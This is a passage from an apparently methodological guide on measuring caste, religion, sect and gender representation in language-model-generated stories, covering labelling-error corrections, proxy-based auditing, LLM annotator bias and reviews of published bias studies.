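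Stories make such errors likely. A labeller may recognise a Dalit character in a story about poverty but miss one who runs a bank. The opposite can happen if the labeller relies on surnames and the stories give surnames to professionals but not to labourers. In the table, each set of stories again has 100 Dalit characters and 900 others, 30% of whom are poor, and the labeller never labels a non-Dalit character as Dalit.

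| Dalit characters the labeller finds | True poverty rate, Dalit and others | True gap | Measured rates | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the poor, 10% of the rest | 30% and 30% | 0 | 79% and 28% | +51 |
| 90% of the poor, 10% of the rest | 20% and 30% | −10 | 69% and 28% | +41 |
| 40% of the poor, 90% of the rest | 50% and 30% | +20 | 31% and 32% | −1 |

Labelling errors create a gap in the top row where none exists, reverse the gap in the middle row, and hide it in the bottom row. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these distortions, since even the labeller in the top row labels 934 of the 1,000 characters correctly.

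TeBlunthuis and colleagues show the same thing with real data, though the error was in the outcome label. They ran 448,000 hand-labelled comments from news sites through Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity classifier. Its labels matched the human ones 92% of the time, but it wrongly marked comments as toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. A regression using its labels showed a small link between a comment's likes and its toxicity, which the human labels did not support. Of the 48 published studies they reviewed that used such classifiers, 85% reported accuracy measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected for the errors.

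### What proxies can and cannot identify

Auditors of lenders faced this difficulty first. BISG, which estimates borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, was used to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Critics then found that the method tended to exaggerate disparities, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why.

In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods have 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group will measure a gap of 100 points. In another version,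 the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and the auditor measures a gap of 46 points when the true gap is 10.

The alternative is to weight each person's outcome by their probability of belonging to each group, which applies fractional counting to outcomes. Bogen reports that the US consumer finance regulator has worked this way, while Meta assigns people to a group once the probability passes 50%. Weighting recovers the correct gap of 40 points in the first version but gives about 18 instead of 10 in the second. Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough data, weighting gives the correct gap if people with the same proxy value have the same average outcome whatever their group. On about 17 million US mortgage applications, with location as the only proxy, weighting underestimated racial gaps, while assigning groups by a cut-off mostly overestimated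 them, by an amount that varied with the cut-off.

For text, this condition holds in a common design where two users' prompts differ only by name, because the model cannot treat two people called Jordan differently by race. It can fail in generated stories, where the plot may suggest that one Jordan is both Black and poor, while the name list gives every Jordan the same probability of being Black.

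Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, study what an auditor can learn without that condition when one dataset has proxies and outcomes, another has proxies and groups, and none has all three. They prove that the gap is unidentifiable unless the proxies fully determine each person's group or outcome, or the auditor adds an assumption such as the one above. Unidentifiable means that several different gaps fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not help.

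An auditor can calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data. If a share *p* of the people with some name belong to a group, and a share *q* of them have the outcome, the share with both is at least max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and at most min(*p*, *q*). Take 100 characters with one name, of whom 40 are leaders, and 100 with another, of whom 60 are. Suppose 95% of people with the first name belong to a group and 5% of those with the second do, and that the characters divide in the same way. At least 35 of the 40 leaders with the first name must belong to the group, since only five characters with that name do not. Across both names, between 35% and 45% of the group's characters are leaders, compared with 55% to 65% of the others. The group is therefore behind by 10 to 30 points, without assuming anything about which characters are mislabelled.

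With less distinctive names, say 70% and 30%, the group could be anywhere from 80 points behind to 40 points ahead, yet fractional counting would still give a single figure of 8 points behind. Kallus and colleagues call such point estimates "spurious". Their test on mortgage data, which used county and income as proxies for race, gave wide ranges that included both the true gap and zero. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) reports that the average of all the gaps consistent with the data came close to the true gap in its tests. That result is encouraging, but it is not guaranteed to hold for other datasets.

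Evaluators of generated stories have an advantage over a bank's auditor because they can read a sample of the stories and record group and outcome together, which gives them the dataset the auditor lacks. When nobody can collect such data, evaluators can report only bounds on the gap. This happens, for instance, when a company will not let anyone see its users' chats or ask those users about their identity, or when researchers have published group shares and outcomes but deleted the texts.

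### Language models as annotators

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* uses swapped names to show how far a cue can shift a language model's outcome labels. In the experiment, 19 models made over 4 million judgements by answering yes-or-no questions about the person in a short text, such as whether they seemed intelligent or lazy. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

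The effects of names were mostly small, but their direction was often consistent. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group, 116 showed a significant difference from white names. Eighteen of the 19 models were less likely to rate people with Black names as self-disciplined, by 6 percentage points on average. Seventeen were more likely to rate people with Asian names as intelligent, and 18 were less likely to rate them as confident. Every model rated people with Arab names as more hireable, by 7.6 points on average. The study suggests that developers may have overcorrected a kind of bias that outsiders often test for.

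Dialect had much larger effects. The researcher wrote 15 self-introductions in both standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same. The share of "yes" answers fell by 77 points for professional tone, 69 for sounding educated, 31 for being hireable and 18 for being intelligent. Tone is partly a matter of wording, which may explain some of the drop for professional tone but does not explain the drop for intelligence. The experiment compared the models' labels with each other, not with human labels. It also used only 15 introductions, and the researcher created the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so the exact figures may not carry over to natural writing.

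These shifts are a particular danger when one model labels both the group and the outcome. Suppose a story generator describes Black and white characters identically. If the labeller takes the name Tyrone as evidence that a character is Black, and also rates characters with that name lower for self-discipline, it will produce a gap of several points where none exists. The preference for Arab names could likewise hide a real disadvantage in the stories. The outcome can also distort the group label, as when a model labels a character Dalit because the character is poor. In either case, errors in the group and outcome labels fall on the same characters, so the formula for random errors does not apply, even if each set of labels looks accurate when checked alone.

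Using a different model for each task has limited benefit, because the 19 models, from nine organisations, leaned the same way on many questions. Replacing names with placeholders does not remove dialect, which runs through the whole text, so human readers should judge the outcome where dialect is present.

### A validation sample

The remedy is a set of stories that people have labelled for both group and outcome. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that analyses using uncorrected model labels produced false positives 30% to 38% of the time, when the accepted rate was 5%. One correction method brought the rate back to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects, so a small evaluation may not need an automated labeller.

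The evaluator should draw a separate sample from each story model. Sensitivity and specificity measured on one model's stories apply to another's only if the labeller is equally accurate on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this assumption judge invariance. It is doubtful when one model states characters' castes and another only hints at them. Accuracy can also change with the setting, as it did when Gemini labelled Scheduled Caste names in Bihar and Rajasthan. PPV and NPV are even less likely to carry over between models because they also change with the size of the group.

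A simple random sample may contain very few members of a small group. It is better to sample separately from each combination of automated group and outcome labels, take extra stories from the rare combinations, and weight the results to represent the full set. The sample must include characters whom the labeller did not assign to the group, because any members it missed are among them. Readers should not see the automated labels. Ideally, one set of readers judges the group and another judges the outcome from a copy with names masked, so that the readers' stereotypes do not link the two.

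The evaluator next calculates sensitivity and specificity for each group, separately for each outcome. If they are similar across outcomes, the simple formulas are enough. If they differ, the evaluator corrects the count within each outcome and then calculates the rates. In the top row of the earlier table, the labeller marked 27 of the 300 poor characters as Dalit. Dividing by its sensitivity for poor characters, 0.9, gives 30. It marked 7 of the 700 other characters as Dalit, and dividing by its sensitivity for them, 0.1, gives 70. So 30 of the 100 Dalit characters are poor, the same rate as for everyone else, and the false gap of 51 points disappears.

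That correction is fragile because it depends on the exact value of a very low sensitivity. If the sample had given a sensitivity of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the corrected figures would show Dalit characters as poor less often, by 15 points, while a sensitivity of 0.2 would show them as poor more often, by 17 points. The correction is this unstable whenever sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to zero. If the labeller finds no members at all, there is nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that without human data, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

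When a model has labelled the outcome too, the outcome categories themselves contain errors, and a different correction is safer. For each combination, such as "Dalit and poor", the evaluator calculates

corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (automated share in all stories − automated share in the sample)

where λ is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. This is a form of prediction-powered inference. It works whatever pattern the errors follow, as long as the sample, after weighting, represents the full set. The four corrected shares then give the two rates and the gap. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates two software packages for corrections of this type, ppi_py and dsl.

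Every corrected figure needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. For a count, the variance given by Lee and colleagues is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *π*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *π*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

where *p* is the observed share among *n* characters, *π* the corrected share, *s* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ members and *c* the specificity measured on *m*₀ non-members. In the opening example, with hand labels for 100 members and 200 non-members, the estimate is 10% with a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%. The uncorrected interval, 10.5% to 14.5%, is narrower and leaves out the true value. Labelling millions more stories automatically would only narrow the corrected interval to about 6% to 14%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the specificity, so for a count of a small group, extra human labels are best spent on non-members.

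The easier way to get an interval for a gap is to resample the data many times and recalculate the gap each time. Stories from the same prompt resemble each other, so the evaluator should resample whole prompts rather than individual stories. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resampled 82 scientific papers, along with error rates measured on 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments, to put intervals on estimates from 65,704 pairs.

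A hand-labelled sample of a few hundred texts will reveal errors as large as those for dialect, but probably not a 6-point shift caused by names. The evaluator can test for this shift without human labels by swapping the names in several thousand stories and running the outcome labeller again. Any average change must come from the labeller. If that change is as large as the measured gap, or if the corrected interval is too wide to be useful, the evaluator should report the gap from the human labels alone, with its own interval.

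## Measuring caste and religion in generated stories

When a model generates a story with Indian characters, an evaluator has to identify their religion and caste from the text. A wedding scene almost always shows the characters' religion, because somebody recites a prayer or the family visits a place of worship, but it may not indicate their caste unless the story names it.

### What a coder needs to know about caste

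Indians use the word "caste" for both *varna* and *jati*. Varna is the classical ranking of Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers), with Dalits and the Indigenous Adivasi peoples outside it. Jatis are local castes, and there are more than 3,000 of them. The government sorts them into four legal categories to decide who qualifies for reserved jobs and college places.

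Legal categories seldom appear in stories. The name of a jati is more likely to appear, such as Dhobi, a caste of washermen, and the coder then looks it up in government lists, which vary by state. Dhobis are a Scheduled Caste in Uttar Pradesh but an Other Backward Class in Maharashtra, so the coder also needs to know where the story takes place. Indian law also limits Scheduled Caste status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so a Dalit Christian character is not a member of a Scheduled Caste.

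Names are weak evidence of most Indian religions. In *It's All in the Name* (2020), classifiers identified Muslim names in Uttar Pradesh with up to 98% precision, but Hindu, Sikh, Jain and Buddhist names overlapped, and Christian converts often seemed to have kept Hindu names. A mosque, a *gurdwara* (a Sikh temple) or a reading from the Vedas in the story is much better evidence.

Rituals are a weaker cue for caste because many castes share the same rites. Surnames help only in some places. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, found that Gemini did much better with names from Bihar than with names from Rajasthan. The best cue is a caste name in the story, and evaluators may have to ask the model to include one.

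### 7,200 stories from four states

The most detailed study of this kind is *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* by Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, write 500-word stories about births, weddings and deaths in Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. They chose these events because Indian families mark them with rites that differ by religion and caste.

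Half of the prompts simply asked for a story, and the researchers coded those stories for religion. The other half also asked the model to mention the main participants' caste "if and where relevant", and the researchers coded those for caste. Each prompt had three versions:

- The baseline version started afresh every time, so the model had no record of its earlier stories.
- The "another" version included the earlier stories and asked for another one.
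- The "different" version also included them, but asked for a different one.

With 100 stories for every combination, the total is 2 × 3 events × 4 states × 3 versions × 100 = 7,200 stories. Because half of the prompts included a request for caste, the study measures which castes GPT-4 Turbo picks when asked and can't show how often it would have mentioned caste unprompted.

The researchers coded the stories by hand in three rounds. They first listed each story's religious cues (rituals, gods, texts and places of worship) or its caste names. They then used the religious cues to assign a religion, and looked up the castes in central and state government lists. Finally, they searched the web for any caste missing from the lists, and classed it as a hallucination if they found no close match. The table gives examples, all of which except the mosque come from stories set in Uttar Pradesh.

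| In the story | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Annaprasana*, a baby's first-food ceremony, with verses from the Vedas | Hindu | the ceremony and the scripture are both Hindu |
| A mosque | Muslim | a Muslim place of worship |
| A "Saathiya" ceremony with roasted flour, prayers and "the Gods" | uncertain | no cue belongs clearly to one religion |
| A Dhobi family | Scheduled Caste | the state's list includes Dhobis |
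| A "Dashkumar" family | invented | no official list or web page has the name |

The annotators had no disagreements over religious markers, but a cue they agreed on may still belong to more than one religion. Seth and colleagues counted *aarti*, a ritual with lit lamps, and *prasad*, food that worshippers receive after prayers, as signs of Hinduism. Jains also perform aarti, and Sikhs distribute a prasad of their own. A story with no other cue would therefore count as Hindu. This can't have changed the results much in four states with few Jains or Sikhs, but in Punjab, where most people are Sikh, a coder would need cues that Sikhs and Hindus don't share.

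About 8% of the stories had no clear religion, and the researchers generally left them out. An evaluator can check how much this matters by counting the uncertain stories first as all Hindu, then as all non-Hindu. Suppose 90 of 100 stories are Hindu, two are Muslim and eight are uncertain. Hindu stories make up 98% of the coded stories and between 90% and 98% of all stories. Hindus are about 80% of Uttar Pradesh's population according to the census, so the model would over-represent them even if none of the uncertain stories were about Hindus.

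Invented castes are a bigger problem, appearing in 18.2% of the Odisha stories, compared with 4.9% in Tamil Nadu, 2.8% in Rajasthan and 2.4% in Uttar Pradesh. Some of these names may be real. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that even government records document minority castes poorly, and a small community with several English spellings is easy to miss. If some of the names are real, the coding would have removed the groups the study was meant to find. An evaluator should show unmatched names to people from the state before calling them invented, and report the share of unmatched names separately.

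Some real names are ambiguous as well. The researchers treated Vellalars, a group of farming castes in Tamil Nadu, as General. But the state classes several Vellalar communities, including the Kongu Vellalars, as backward, so the name alone doesn't determine the category.

### General castes and Hindus above their share

With the baseline prompt, General castes appeared far more often than their share of the population in every state. In birth stories the excess ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh, and in death stories from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Baseline death stories also used words such as "respected" and "revered" more than death stories from the other two versions of the prompt, which suggests a difference in how castes are portrayed as well as how often they appear.

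Asking for variety had mixed effects. A request for "another" birth story reduced the excess of General castes in all four states, but left them below their share of the population in Rajasthan and Odisha. A request for a "different" one brought Rajasthan close to its actual population but left General castes over-represented in the other three states. In Uttar Pradesh, the excess in birth stories was still 43 points even when the prompt asked for variety.

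With the baseline prompt, Hindus were over-represented in every state and for every event. Requests for variety made a clear difference to religious representation only in Odisha, where the model wrote more stories about tribal rituals but typically called the people "tribal" without naming a tribe. A coder who counts only broad categories would record this as progress, but counting the stories that name a real community would show how little had changed.

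The researchers tested each set of 100 stories against the population with a chi-squared test, which assumes that the stories are independent. Only the baseline stories are independent. Each of the other prompts contained earlier stories, so one early story about a Dalit family could affect all those that followed. Ten separate chains of ten stories would show how much the results vary from chain to chain. With 72 sets and no correction for multiple tests, three or four would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Neither problem casts doubt on a gap of 54 points, but both make the small shifts between "another" and "different" hard to interpret.

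Even if stories should match the census, the population figures are uncertain. The 2011 census did not count Other Backward Classes, so their share has to be estimated from another source, and the General share is whatever remains. Seth and colleagues cite a separate government caste survey from the same year, but Nair (2026) reports in *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors* that the survey's caste data were unusable. Seth and colleagues also give inconsistent totals for the three disadvantaged categories, with 64% of Indians in one place and figures that add up to 69% in another. A five-point error would hardly matter for Uttar Pradesh, but it could change the conclusion for a state where the result is near parity, such as Rajasthan.

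The next census may not settle the matter. It will record caste as an open-ended answer, and Nair reports that a member of a government panel on backward classes warned that officials have no legal power to merge different entries afterwards.

### What a broad category hides in a marriage

In everyday Indian usage, a marriage is inter-caste if the partners come from different jatis. Seth and colleagues had statistics only on marriages between General castes, Other Backward Classes and Scheduled Castes, so they coded the wedding stories by these categories. They left out Scheduled Tribes, for which there were no figures. Under this rule, a marriage between a Brahmin and a Rajput counts as within-caste because both are General.

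The researchers expected few inter-caste marriages, since many families still regard them as taboo. About 5% of Indian marriages were inter-caste in a 2012 survey cited by Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima Alunty*. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote considerably more of them than actually occur in any of the four states. Seth and colleagues suggest that it may have picked each partner's caste independently. If *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i*, the chance that two independently chosen partners belong to different groups is

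Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The table works this out for three sets of invented shares.

| Shares the partners come from | Calculation | Couples from different groups |
|---|---|---|
| General 30%, Other Backward Classes 50%, Scheduled Castes 20% | 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.16 | 62% |
| General 80%, Other Backward Classes 15%, Scheduled Castes 5% | 0.16 + 0.1275 + 0.0475 | 34% |
| The 30%, 50% and 20% groups, each made up of ten equal jatis | 1 − 10 × (0.03² + 0.05² + 0.02²) | 96% |

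In the same population, the partners belong to different broad legal categories in 62% of couples and to different jatis in 96%. Using only the broad categories therefore misses 34 of every 100 couples, though most Indians would call those couples inter-caste. An evaluator should record each partner's jati first and then group the jatis into legal categories, because nobody can recover the jatis from the categories.

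Seth and colleagues applied the formula to each state's population and found that the results largely fitted, though they acknowledge that the model was probably drawing on something closer to its training data. The better test uses the caste shares in the model's own stories. If 80% of the partners in its wedding stories were General, pairing partners at random would produce 34% mixed couples. A rate of 60% would mean that the model produced mixed couples more often than chance.

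A prompt that asks for caste "where relevant" encourages stories in which caste stands in the couple's way, and wedding stories from the variety prompts often used words such as "barriers" and "acceptance". A high rate of inter-caste marriage could arise because the model tends to write this plot or because it pairs characters without regard to caste, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

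### Does the winner take all?

Seth and colleagues conjecture that GPT-4 Turbo exaggerates imbalances in its training data, so that a group with even a slight advantage in the data dominates the output almost completely. They call this "winner-take-all". If they are right, adding more text about minorities may not be enough to fix the problem.

One simple way to express the idea is to suppose that group *i* makes up a share *q*ᵢ of the relevant training text, and that its share of the stories is

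*q*ᵢᵏ / Σⱼ *q*ⱼᵏ

With *k* = 1, the model reproduces the shares in its data. With *k* = 3, a group with 70% of the text gets 93% of the stories. Turning 55% of the text into 88% of the stories takes a *k* of 10, which is a strong form of the claim. An evaluator could test this form by adding text about the smaller group. The output should change little until that group nearly catches up, and then change quickly.

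OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so the study could not observe *q* and compared the stories with the population instead. Muslims are 14% of Indians, but they could appear in only 2% of the English text about birth rituals in Rajasthan, partly because writers may use "ritual" more for Hindu ceremonies. A model that reproduced such text faithfully would look just as skewed. Seth and colleagues reply that sources such as Wikipedia contain plenty of material about Indian Muslims. That makes it unlikely that Indian Muslims are completely absent from the training data, but it doesn't show what share of the relevant text is about them.

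The caste results also complicate the conjecture. General castes are only about a third of the population, so if they won, their advantage must have been in the text, not in their numbers. They fell below their population share in some of the "another" stories. A strict winner-take-all rule would not predict this, although the model was then reacting to its own earlier stories.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Seth and colleagues blame likelihood maximisation, but this rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training data, not for always choosing the most common option. They also ran the model at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature would have favoured likely words more. The later stage of training, which rewards preferred replies, seems a more plausible cause because it tends to make a model's answers more alike. Researchers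 could check this with an open model such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training data. They could count how often each religion appears in the training texts about Indian weddings, then compare those shares with the shares in the model's stories before and after the later training.

### Caste tests on newer models

Most later tests of caste bias ask the model for a word or a number. Christopher's *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* (*MIT Technology Review*, October 2025) reported a test of GPT-5 developed with Jay Chooi, a Harvard undergraduate. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), when GPT-5 had to complete short sentences, it often filled in "Dalit" for a sewage cleaner and overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin" for someone clever. Such sentences reveal an association, but they also push the model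 to name a caste when it might not do so in an ordinary story.

*DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan et al., 2025) tested nine models on social, economic, educational and political stereotypes. Bias scores were especially high when Dalits or Shudras were compared with dominant castes. The tasks have models match words or roles to people of different castes, so they too measure constrained choices.

Naik and colleagues audited how models judge matches, using real profiles from Shaadi.com, an Indian matrimonial site. They varied the caste (the four varnas and Dalits) and income in each profile and had models from five families, including GPT, Gemini and the Indian model BharatGPT, rate the match out of ten. The models rated same-caste matches up to about 30% higher than inter-caste ones. Ratings fell as the distance between the castes grew, with a further drop for Dalit candidates.

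The models gave these ratings from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste, on questions such as social acceptance. A model that correctly predicted a prejudiced family's reaction would score as biased. Ranking profiles this way on a matchmaking site would still harm Dalit users, but the ratings aren't evidence that the model would treat a Dalit worse when writing in its own voice. They also contrast with the many inter-caste weddings GPT-4 Turbo wrote, since a model can write freely about couples whose match it would rate poorly. ImplicitBBQ, where caste had the highest bias scores of any trait, also used fixed answers.

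There is less evidence from free text. University of Washington researchers had eight earlier models generate conversations about race and caste, and seven produced significant amounts of biased text, particularly about caste. *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) used surnames as caste cues in five studies covering a wide range of Indian occupations and every district, and also found a bias in which groups the models represented.

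The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's July 2026 audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude includes both sentence completions and longer texts. When the prompt named a successful entrepreneur called Sunita Kamble, Gemini described a Dalit founder of a sustainable packaging company who created opportunities for marginalised women. When the surname was Sharma, it described the founder of a venture-backed health technology company. Both women succeed, so counting successful characters would show no difference, and the coder has to record the kind of success.

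The audit also had the models polish professional biographies. Gemini removed "Dalit" from "Dalit researcher", while Grok more often kept it. Christopher describes a similar case in which ChatGPT, while editing an application by the Dalit sociologist Dhiraj Singha, changed his surname to Sharma, a high-caste name. An evaluator can measure this kind of erasure by the share of rewrites that keep an identity the user has stated.

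For these examples, the Center doesn't give the number of runs per prompt or the model versions. In one run Claude wrote "As a Dalit physician", and in another it deleted "Dalit" from a different woman's biography, so a single output is poor evidence of how a model usually responds. The completions are also hard to code. For a sewage cleaner, Gemini and Grok both suggested the name Rajesh Kumar, which is common to many castes and so belongs in the unknown class. For a manual scavenger, someone who removes human waste by hand, Grok suggested Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname clearly indicates a Dalit community.

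Together, the newer tests make it likely that recent models still associate castes with occupations and status. None of them repeats the count of castes in whole stories, so they don't show whether General castes are still as dominant as they were in GPT-4 Turbo's stories.

### Religion outside India

Models also seem to favour the majority religion elsewhere. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models assign religions to invented people and compared the results with the US population. Most of the invented people were Christian or unaffiliated, while Hindus, Jews and Muslims were rare or absent in most groups. A single sample can easily miss a small religion by chance, but repeated absence across many samples is stronger evidence that a model underrepresents it.

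When the prompt states a religion, the coder doesn't have to identify it and can focus on how the model uses it. Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, collected 432 pieces of financial advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The adviser and the client were each Christian, Muslim, Hindu or non-religious, and the client wanted to buy shares, a house or life insurance. Only 12% to 18% of the texts, depending on the model and the decision, counted as unbiased. When the adviser and client shared a religion, the advice almost always mentioned it.

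Much of this depends on what counts as bias. The prompt told the model the adviser's and the client's religions, and a Muslim client who avoids interest might welcome advice that takes this into account. The clearest problem is that non-religious clients often received appeals based on the adviser's faith. A count of religious words would miss this, so a coder has to record whose religion each cue reflects. The design has only three texts for each combination of model, decision and pair of religions, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

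The effects of other traits in the prompt can be mistaken for effects of religion. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) searched stories and to-do lists in South Asian languages for words that were unusually common for one identity. One example is "fight", in an Urdu story about a divorced Muslim man with a child. Divorce alone might explain the word, so testing for an effect of religion requires a comparison with a divorced Hindu man.

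### Where sect is the division that matters

In Lebanon, a person's sect determines which political offices they can hold and which religious court handles their marriage, so the labels "Muslim" and "Christian" are too broad there, just as the caste category "General" is too broad for describing an Indian wedding. Datasets of generated stories often label religion but not sect. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a set of children's stories in eight languages, combines 27 nationalities with six religious labels. Iranian and Saudi characters can both be labeled "Muslim", although most Iranians are Shia and most Saudis are Sunni.

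A coder can keep the religion code and add a second one for sect. Many of the cues that worked in India then stop being enough:

| In the story | Religion | Sect |
|---|---|---|
| A family breaks its Ramadan fast | Muslim | unknown |
| Mourners march to commemorate the killing of Hussein, Muhammad's grandson | Muslim | Shia |
| A village celebrates the feast of Saint Maron | Christian | Maronite |
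| A family celebrates Christmas on 6 January | Christian | probably Armenian Orthodox |
| A couple lives in the Chouf mountains | unknown | unknown, but Druze or Maronite are likely |

A place can support another cue to sect, but it shouldn't decide the code. Lebanese sects are concentrated in particular areas, and *ℓBISG* (2026) named such areas in its prompts to generate typical names for each sect. But the areas it listed for different sects overlap: the Chouf appears for both Druze and Maronite families, and Tripoli for both Sunni and Greek Orthodox ones.

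Names also identify some religious groups much more reliably than others. Dasanaike found that Gemini recognised nearly all Armenian Orthodox voters by name but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics. If a coder relied on names, a model that wrote about both groups equally often would seem to underrepresent Greek Catholics.

Sunni characters pose a different difficulty, because many everyday signs of Sunni life are common to all Muslims. An evaluator may therefore code a story about an ordinary Sunni family as unknown but one about Shia mourning as Shia. Counting every unmarked Muslim character as Sunni would overcount Sunnis, while excluding all unmarked characters would undercount them. The evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing events on which the sects differ. A story about a marriage contract or a religious court is more likely to reveal a character's sect than one about a birthday. The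 evaluator should also report the share of Muslim characters whose sect is unidentified, alongside the count for each sect.

Pakistan requires different sect codes. Most Pakistanis are Sunni, and *PakBBQ* (Hashmat, Mirza and Raza, 2025) mentions two Sunni movements, the Barelvis and the Deobandis, as important divisions. A festival at a saint's shrine suggests Barelvis, since many Deobandis disapprove of such practices. Shia Muslims visit shrines too, however, so the coder needs a second cue. PakBBQ also covers Ahmadis, who consider themselves Muslims but whom Pakistan's constitution declares non-Muslim. A coder who labels them either Muslim or non-Muslim takes a side in that dispute. A separate code for Ahmadis avoids this and lets readers add them to whichever total they need.

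PakBBQ's multiple-choice results suggest that adding local groups can reveal problems that translated questions miss. In English, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 88% of the questions translated directly from the US original, but only 49% of those newly written for Pakistan. The new questions also cover region and formality of language, and they may be harder, so the gap can't all be attributed to sect.

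Sects can have their own divisions, such as the four main schools of law in Sunni Islam, which can give different answers on prayer or inheritance. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) tested 26 models with 800 questions, each offering one answer per school. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split, but after correction for the number of models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 had a statistically significant preference. Evaluators of stories can usually ignore the schools, since few characters would mention theirs, but the school may matter more than the sect when evaluating a chatbot that answers questions about inheritance.

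## Counting gender when there are more than two categories

Most English stories mark gender with a pronoun in the first few lines, which makes it look easier to code than caste or sect. Pronouns work well for counting women and men, but they are weaker evidence that a character is non-binary, because "they", the pronoun many non-binary people use, has several other uses.

### What a pronoun reveals

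In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) sorts uses of "they" into plural (several people), generic (nobody in particular, as in "Any doctor knows their limits") and specific singular (one definite person). A writer may call a specific lawyer "they" because the lawyer is non-binary or because the reader doesn't know the lawyer's gender. Hartmann puts both cases in the same category, so even labeling every "they" correctly would not give a count of non-binary people.

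Language models have become good at separating the three uses. In 2021, *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* reported that an early model, BERT, distinguished singular from plural "they" poorly. Hartmann gave 174 Reddit comments to 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of 48 of the people, though one person scored 95.7%.

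The best model was still significantly worse on the specific singular than on the plural. Hartmann estimates that it would reach 98.6% accuracy on ordinary text, where the plural is by far the most common use. A model can therefore have high overall accuracy and still be weak on the use that matters most here. Hartmann also left out comments that were impossible to resolve, so the test doesn't show whether a model can identify them.

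"He" and "she" are imperfect signs of gender too. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) point out in *MISGENDERED* that people who use these pronouns do not necessarily have a binary gender. Using a neopronoun, a newer pronoun such as "xe", also does not make someone non-binary.

### A coding rule with three labels

An evaluator can record the pronoun and the gender in separate columns. If a character's pronoun is "he" or "she" and nothing in the text suggests otherwise, the coder can enter "man" or "woman", since an invented character has no private identity that the text leaves out. For everyone else there are three labels:

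- "Non-binary" means that the text says so, in words such as "non-binary" or "neither a man nor a woman".
- "Unspecified" means that the text gives no sign of the person's gender.
- "Cannot tell" means that the text gives a sign with more than one reasonable reading.

| Passage | Pronoun | Gender | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr Rivera came out as non-binary at medical school. She still has the badge." | she | non-binary | the statement outweighs the pronoun |
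| "A patient had left their umbrella in the waiting room." | they | unspecified | the narrator doesn't know who the patient was |
| "Alex tied their mask. They had run this ward for ten years." | they | cannot tell | Alex may be non-binary, or the model may be avoiding gender |

If two nurses join Alex and the coder can't tell whether "they" means Alex or all three, the label is again "cannot tell". A character who uses "xe" in a story with no other gender cues also gets this label, though most readers would probably take the character to be non-binary. An evaluator who wants to measure readers' perceptions can survey a sample of readers and adjust the rule.

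Suppose a model writes about 100 surgeons, of whom two are labelled "non-binary", seven "cannot tell" and eleven "unspecified". The evaluator should report that between 2% and 9% are non-binary. An evaluator who counted every singular "they" as non-binary could report as much as 20%.

### Appearing unasked and respecting a stated pronoun

An evaluator can measure how often non-binary characters appear when the prompt doesn't ask for them, or test whether a model uses the pronouns that a prompt states. Only the pronoun test has a correct answer. If the prompt says that Aamari uses "xe", "he" is wrong. In the first measurement, the right share of non-binary surgeons, for example, depends on the reference distribution.

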